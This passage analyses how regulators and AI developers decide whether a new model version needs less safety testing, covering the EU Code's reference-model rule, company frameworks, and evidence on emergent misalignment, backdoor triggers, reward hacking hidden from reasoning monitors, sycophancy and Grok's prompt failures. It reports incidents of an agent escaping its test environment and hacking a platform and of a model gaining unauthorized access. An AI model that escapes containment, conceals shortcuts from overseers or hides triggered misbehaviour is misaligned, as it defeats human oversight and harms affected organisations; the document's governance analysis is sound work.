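A reference model loses its status if it stops meeting the conditions, for example because a serious incident gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to deal with any version that relied on it, either by finding another reference model to which the version is similarly safe or by doing all the omitted work, including the outside evaluation.

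Device law has no comparable duty, and recalling a predicate does not by itself reopen the clearance of devices that relied on it. Under a rule like the Code's, the makers of any surgical mesh that had directly cited a recalled product would have had to find a sound predicate or supply the missing evidence.

A developer could replace a version before the six-month deadline, though. Other parts of the Code can require faster action. The Code gives a serious incident involving a similar model, which includes the reference model, as an example of a reason to update a Model Report within a reasonable time. If the developer finds that a version's risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the version as necessary.

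A developer could also abuse the option to find another reference model. Suppose attackers discover a phrase that disables the safeguards of both version A and version B, and A loses its status as a reference. The developer might then name an older model with similar benchmark scores as B's new reference. The condition on known differences should prevent this if the older model resists the phrase, but the substitution could succeed if the older model has the same weakness and nobody has tested it.

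If chains are allowed, a fault may also take longer to affect the status of later versions. The six-month duty applies to a version whose own reference model has lost its status, so when A loses its status, the duty covers B, but it covers C only if B loses its status too. A fault that B clearly shares should disqualify B immediately. If the developer is unsure whether B shares the fault, C could keep its exemptions while the developer investigates.

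### Legal force and signatories

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. By the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A developer can use another method but has to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

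The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many signatories make no model advanced enough to fall under the Safety and Security chapter, so the number of companies that could use Appendix 2 is much smaller than the number of signatories.

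### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself or have others test them, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. A regulation that took effect on August 10 governs how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

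The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the Act. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the topics included protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring of models after release. Appendix 2 relaxes duties on outside evaluation and monitoring, so a developer that had relied on it would probably have to say so in its answers.

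The most serious inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes that reporting. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing.

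Even if those lawyers are right, the incidents could still affect comparisons. A reference model loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the Code does not limit those grounds to events after release. A developer would find it hard to keep using a released model as a reference for loss of control or cyberattacks if it closely resembled one that had broken out of a test.

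In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, Cornelißen reports. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model's withdrawal under these powers, and no known case has tested a claim that one model was similarly safe to another.

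### Has any developer used the rule?

No developer is publicly known to have used Appendix 2, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, evidently expected that some would want to. It included a section on similarly safe models in a sample safety framework that developers can copy (METR, 2025).

No company is known to have relied on the rule, but that is weak evidence that none has. A developer makes its case in a report to the AI Office, not to the public, and a version that qualifies needs no published summary. Researchers could trace the ancestry of medical devices through FDA's public summaries, but at present only the AI Office could do the same for AI models.

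## How do AI developers decide that a new version needs less testing?

Developers were deciding which versions needed less testing well before the EU wrote its comparison route. Since 2023 the largest companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do once a model could cause them. The frameworks also name changes, called reassessment triggers, that oblige the company to assess a model again. A version that doesn't set off a trigger can get much lighter testing.

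### The current triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis of a released model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. The comparison includes models analyzed only in a system card, the safety report that developers publish alongside a release.

For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of the models it has already analyzed. A released model that was no more capable than its predecessor but more willing to deceive people would not set off the capability trigger, though Anthropic would have to cover it in its next general report. Neither rule gives a number for "significantly".

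In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google committed to assessing each new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That sentence gives no baseline for the increase, so Google could be comparing a new version with the previous one (a rolling comparison) or with the last one it assessed (a fixed anchor).

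OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI applies the framework to a new or updated deployment when that deployment has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing safeguards report addresses its risks.

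OpenAI says this covers every frontier model it plans to release and any significant change in deployment that makes existing reports out of date, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). It also covers incremental updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, but only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This last rule is partly circular, because OpenAI has to do some testing to discover an unexpected increase.

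OpenAI adds that a model it has fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High level will usually need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

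Suppose a model has reached High in biology and OpenAI has written a safeguards report for it. Under the threshold rule, an update that is noticeably more useful to a weapon maker, but nowhere near Critical, might need no new assessment because the existing report already addresses the High level. Whether this is safe depends on how much margin OpenAI left when it judged those safeguards sufficient.

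In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU law, OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch model evaluations" when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a revised report. It doesn't promise to run them every time.

According to the same document, OpenAI will consider a six-monthly update to a model's report unnecessary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice, or if OpenAI expects to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models quickly enough could use the second exemption often. These rules may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

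### Why developers dropped the numbers

The early frameworks set numerical triggers for new tests. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required them after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of training methods, so doubling both raises it fourfold. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, used a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold rise. These differences suggest that nobody had strong evidence for any one figure.

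Post-training can improve a model without much extra computation, so Anthropic also required tests every three months. In October 2024 it changed this to six months' worth of accumulated post-training improvements, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

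Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made computing power a poorer guide to when a new version needs testing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", and its revised framework that year didn't tie testing to a multiple of computing power. Anthropic dropped its fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a dangerous threshold, so it relies on written arguments about risk.

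The old triggers were easier to apply consistently. Two people with the same training records should get roughly the same figure for effective compute, but they could see every test result and still disagree about whether a model is "significantly" more capable. The new wording rightly focuses on capability, but it leaves the developer much more discretion.

### Releases that relied on an earlier model

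Anthropic applied the fourfold rule when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, using Claude Opus 4, released that May, as the reference model. Anthropic concluded that the new version had neither a fourfold rise in effective compute nor six months of post-training improvements, so its policy didn't require a comprehensive assessment. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, had risen from 72.5 to 74.5 percent. Anthropic ran a smaller set of tests anyway, kept the stricter safeguards it had introduced for Opus 4, and published the results as an addendum to the earlier system card.

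OpenAI also published an addendum instead of a full system card for GPT-5.1 in November 2025, with GPT-5 as the reference model. It referred readers to the GPT-5 system card for its overall approach to safeguards. It repeated its standard safety tests and added tests of how the model handles mental health and users' emotional reliance on it. The new tests are a good sign, since a purely mechanical comparison would have repeated only the old ones.

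When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it pointed to o3's system card instead of publishing a new one, on the grounds that both use the same underlying model. But o3-pro uses more computation on each answer, which is a change in affordances. OpenAI says that it tests models at their highest-capability settings. The comparison is sound if the tests of o3 used about as much computation as o3-pro does, but much weaker otherwise.

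OpenAI's public case for less testing was weakest for GPT-4.1. It released the model to software developers on April 14, 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems said the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3. OpenAI had released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have checked that comparison when GPT-4.1 launched. OpenAI also published some of GPT-4.1's safety scores on a web page in May, a month after customers started using the model.

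A model that is less capable than o3 is probably less useful for making a weapon, so the comparison supports part of OpenAI's decision. The comparison is much weaker evidence about how the model tends to behave, because a less capable model can still be more likely to deceive its users or have refusals that are easier to bypass.

### Reports that cover several models at once

Anthropic has since moved much of its risk analysis out of individual releases. As practice for possible later obligations, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the report covered Opus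 4 and 4.1 and also applied its conclusion to future models within a stated scope, so Anthropic had in effect cleared some versions before building them.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed the report. Anthropic's policy, rewritten that month, then made periodic reports the main type. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic still publishes system cards for individual releases, but says it requires risk reports to be more thorough.

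A periodic report can cover how a company's models, monitoring and security work together, which a comparison of two versions misses. Anthropic must also use each report to disclose noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last one and to review its decisions to put new models into internal use between reports. But reports can lag behind releases. The August 2026 report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5, so the public had to rely on a system card and any separate analysis for that model.

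A report may also examine some models more closely than others. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and gives the company's other models about a page. This is reasonable if those two are the most dangerous in every relevant way. But models don't always rank in the same order on every capability. For example, Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall but weaker in some areas.

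### How far a conclusion carries over

In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies) that affects their behavior everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It offers four kinds of evidence. One is its experience with earlier Anthropic models, from which it infers that the current ones are unlikely to have such a problem. The other three are experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case experience with earlier models would be misleading.

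Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

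If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough harm, that conclusion should also hold for a version that is no more capable and has no new affordances. Comparison with the earlier model gives little reassurance about a more capable successor, even one that behaves the same way in every test, because the successor may no longer have the limitation that made the earlier model safe. For such a successor, Anthropic would need good evidence about its propensities and safeguards, which METR found to be the weaker part of the case.

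Extending a conclusion about one model to weaker models is safer, provided the conclusion was sound. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was little catastrophic risk from automated research by "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". METR (2026) found the argument inadequately supported in the version it first reviewed, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

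### Who makes the judgment

A good argument for clearing most versions with less testing is that expert evaluators are scarce. Anthropic's experience with its three-month rule also suggests that frequent mandatory tests can make each test less thorough. A company that spends little time testing a version like Opus 4.1 can spend more on a model with new abilities, where an unfamiliar danger is more likely.

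The developer chooses the reference model, the tests and the meaning of words such as "significant", which is the weakness of this approach. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version of Google's rules, credits the company with improvements but concludes that Google still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

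Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on such a judgment. The company revised the threshold on July 8, 2026, a week before the date that its August report covers. Under the revision, a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue on trend instead of accelerating. That argument is reasonable, but the decision also affects outside scrutiny, because Anthropic's policy requires external review if a model has crossed the threshold and the public report leaves out important information.

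In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Competent reviewers with extensive access to the evidence can therefore doubt a developer's judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that judgment determines how much scrutiny the model gets.

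METR could raise that doubt because Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR's October reviewers had only the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any finding depended on it.

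## Can a small change to a model sharply alter its behavior?

Clearance by comparison works only if a small change to a model has a small effect on its behavior. Most small changes probably do have small effects, but there are serious exceptions. Since 2025, researchers and developers have drastically altered models' behavior with a few thousand training examples, a new mix of reward signals or a few lines of instructions. In some of these cases, the developer's usual tests found nothing wrong.

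### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. When they then asked the model about topics unrelated to code, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

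In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was about 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after finding the answers interesting, but 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, but would still be far too high for a consumer product.

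Betley and colleagues also trained one copy of GPT-4o on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. Neither copy became misaligned, so the apparent intent behind the answers seems to matter more than the code. In another experiment, the training answers were insecure only if the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned only when that phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found no misalignment.

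*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the team generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. In all eight subjects, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice and then suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

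The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones. This is worrying because a developer is more likely to let subtle errors into its training data by mistake.

Wang and colleagues found a plausible mechanism. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many distinct features. One feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, had become more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the bad behavior.

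On this account, pretraining gives a model the material for many characters, and a little training on bad answers brings out a bad one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features that support good behavior become less active at the same time.

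If the mechanism is right, the amount of training is a poor predictor of how much a model's behavior can change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest form of a common add-on for adjusting a model's weights.

### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, with its largest change on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of two training runs that differed in their random starting conditions. Three others did so in only one run. A developer could therefore test the model from one run, find it safe, and get a misaligned one by repeating the same training.

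The two consistently affected models were also among the largest, so Schreiber and Goldstein suggested that size matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. It also found that the overall rate of misalignment can be low even when one behavior, such as deception, has changed substantially. A regulator who set a limit on the overall rate could miss that change.

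Rates of misalignment in other studies vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of unrelated prompts. Dickson's 2025 study of open models found rates well under 1 percent, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to details as minor as the length of the training answers. It suggests that some reported misalignment may come from quirks of the data and tests rather than a stable change in the model.

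These disagreements weaken any claim that narrow training generally corrupts a model. They don't give developers a reason to skip tests, though, because nobody can yet reliably predict which combination of model and data will be harmless. Better forecasts may be possible, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict some of the variation in its answers afterward.

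One remedy is to stop training earlier. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 percent of its skill at writing insecure code by the eighth of 40 training steps and was not yet measurably misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. Another remedy is to retrain the model on good examples. OpenAI reduced the measured misalignment of its insecure-code model to zero with 120 examples of secure code.

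A fix that succeeds in testing may still leave a problem for some users. Schreiber and Goldstein describe inoculation prompting, which changes the training data to limit the spread of unwanted behavior. It cut misaligned answers from about 20 percent to 3 percent in GPT-4.1-mini, but certain prompts could bring much of the behavior back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites evidence that three mitigations used in production reduced misalignment but also made some of it appear only in particular contexts, a few of which were harmless.

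### Would a normal update have this effect?

Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than deliberate training on thousands of bad answers, which no sensible developer would do to a product. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to do this in its own training environments became misaligned in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but they found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

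Developers often penalize a model for taking shortcuts. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

The model mostly learned to stop writing about its shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts as before.

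In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was excluded from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the misplaced penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since a model may find more shortcuts as training continues even without the penalty.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, but it is still a difficult case for clearance by comparison. A reviewer who checked for shortcuts only by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google found the problem by also examining the solutions.

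### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

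The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ASR hip had also combined parts that each seemed acceptable.

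OpenAI had tested the whole update too. The results of its automated tests, including those of behavior, were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model before launch, noticed that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

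OpenAI monitored early use and by Sunday, April 27, could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

A comparison based on OpenAI's own tests would have cleared this update. If the rule were only that scores must fall within set limits, the testers' unease would not affect the decision. The EU's Code of Practice is better in this respect because it also covers cases where the developer has other reasonable grounds to think that risk has increased. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and it now says it will treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment.

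### Changing the instructions

A developer can sharply change a model's behavior without any training. On July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company said the update accidentally restored old instructions. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports that these instructions required Grok to reply "just like a human" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

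After an update, Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Readers discovered the failure because the posts were public. The same failure in private conversations could have lasted longer.

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech. A reviewer who compared only the weights would therefore have found no difference at all. The cause is harder to isolate than xAI's explanation implies, because the company had also changed Grok's published instructions at about that time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new ones told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

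A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok not to name Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee.

Experiments suggest that the form of a prompt can matter as much as its content. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of bad financial advice into a model's context and then asked it unrelated questions. Of the scored answers, 32.4 percent were misaligned when the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with 0.7 percent when the same advice appeared as documents. Risky sports advice produced almost the same contrast. A developer that reused approved text in a new format could not assume that the approval still held.

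### Adding tools and computation

New tools can change both what a model can do and what it tends to do. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model inferred it should agree with the company or its owner. Without a search tool, this tendency would have been much harder to see, and perhaps less influential. xAI changed the system prompt in response.

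The effect on capability is easier to measure. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored 25.4 percent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, and 38.6 percent with web search and the ability to run code. A version that ran several copies of the model in parallel reached 44.4 percent. A regulator would probably consider a 19-point gain a major advance if it came from a new model.

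Extra computation is especially useful if a user can check many attempts automatically. In a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, and found at least one correct solution for 56 percent with 250 attempts. An attacker who can test whether a break-in has worked could use a model the same way, so an assessment that allowed one attempt would be poor evidence of what the model can do in a deployment that allows hundreds.

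More computation can also make a model safer. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that giving the company's reasoning models more time to think often made them harder to manipulate. A developer that cuts this time to save money might therefore make a model easier to manipulate as well as less capable.

### Reducing numerical precision

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits, a process called quantization, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Its average accuracy usually stays about the same. But Abhinav Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that many individual answers can still change, with some correct answers becoming wrong and a similar number of wrong ones becoming correct. Two versions could therefore pass a test of equal accuracy and still give wrong answers to different users.

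Rounding a model's weights can also undo a safeguard. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget particular content, such as dangerous technical knowledge. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the content they were supposed to have forgotten. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, that rose to 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

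In August 2025 Anthropic tried to fix how some of its servers handled numerical precision when choosing each piece of text. The change exposed a software fault that sometimes discarded the most probable choice, and the quality of Claude's answers fell. Users reported the decline, but Anthropic's tests missed it, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

### Evidence that most changes are minor

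These cases don't show how often an ordinary update goes wrong, because researchers look for surprising failures and journalists report scandals. Some of the best evidence against sharp changes comes from control conditions. In OpenAI's experiments, training on thousands of correct answers in a narrow subject did not cause broad misalignment. Even deliberately insecure training data had no consistent effect on most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

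The controls don't establish that harmless data has no effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Rim and colleagues, who found that benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent in dense models, which use all their weights for every answer. This effect is much smaller than in the worst cases of emergent misalignment, but a developer might fine-tune a model many times.

Google DeepMind researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, appeared to contribute little. If this holds for other models, an update that repeats only the later stages should usually leave those properties intact. But the finding comes from Google's normal training, so it may not hold when a developer gets the rewards wrong,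 as OpenAI did in April 2025.

Moderate quantization also tends to preserve a model's behavior fairly well. In a 2024 study, Junyuan Hong and colleagues found that models whose weights were rounded to four bits largely kept their scores on tests of qualities such as privacy, fairness and resistance to attack. Rounding to three bits lowered scores much more.

OpenAI's history is also mildly reassuring. By May 2025, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it appears to have withdrawn only the sycophantic one. The others may have had less visible faults that went unnoticed.

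### Which changes could a regulator presume minor?

The size of a change is a poor guide, whether a regulator measures it in training examples, lines of text or computing power. It is more useful to ask what the change affects. The evidence supports different presumptions for different kinds of change, though some of them rest on only one or two cases:

| Change | Reasonable presumption |
|---|---|
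| Restoring an earlier assessed version with the same prompt, tools and settings | Minor, unless someone has since found a fault in it |
| Adding a filter that can only block answers | Minor for misuse, though it may block legitimate requests |
| Removing a tool or reducing computation | Minor for dangerous capabilities, but not for resistance to manipulation |
| Rounding the weights moderately | Minor if the developer repeats the safety tests and the model does not depend on unlearning |
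| Fine-tuning on carefully checked, correct answers | Probably minor, but only after tests well outside the subject of the training |
| Changing rewards or adding unchecked training data | Not minor |
| Changing instructions about personality, values or whom to trust | Not minor |
| Adding a powerful tool or allowing much more computation | Not minor |

A change that is not minor does not always need a full assessment. If a developer gives a model a web browser, for example, assessors may be able to concentrate on cyberattacks and the model's ability to act without supervision. A change to the rewards used in training needs a wider search, because the harm may appear in an unrelated subject.

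A regulator could let a developer make an urgent repair immediately and test it afterward, even if the repair is a risky kind of change, as OpenAI's quick edit to the system prompt was in April 2025. It should be less lenient about a release that combines several changes that each looked harmless alone. This was the case with the April update that OpenAI was repairing.

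## How could two model versions be shown to be equivalent?

Even a change that a regulator presumes to be minor usually needs some testing. Two versions almost never get identical scores, because a test contains a limited number of items and a model's answers vary between runs. The regulator therefore has to decide how large a difference it will accept and how confident it needs to be that the true difference is smaller.

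### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer gives two versions 100 harmful requests each. The old version complies with 10 and the new one with 18. By an ordinary significance test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the versions were really the same. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if that chance is less than one in twenty, so the developer could report "no significant difference" although compliance has nearly doubled. The results are compatible with a true increase of anything from zero to about 16 percentage points.

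*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. A regulator that accepted such results as evidence of equivalence would reward poor testing, since a developer that tried only 20 requests would hardly ever find a significant difference.

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can make a trivial difference statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. But the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point margin the researchers chose.

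Claims of equivalence rarely come with a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

### Testing against a margin

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester first sets an equivalence margin, then assumes that the versions differ by at least that much unless the data rule it out, so a developer with too little data fails the test.

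The standard method is called two one-sided tests. Let D be the new version's rate minus the old version's, and let m be the margin. One test checks whether the data rule out a D of +m or higher, and the other checks whether they rule out a D of −m or lower. If both are ruled out at the 5 percent level, the tester declares the versions equivalent. An easier way to get the same answer is to check that the entire 90 percent confidence interval for D lies between −m and +m. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5 percent because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once. Lakens traces the approach to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

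A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests. The tester rules out that the new version is worse by m or more, but doesn't limit how much better it can be.

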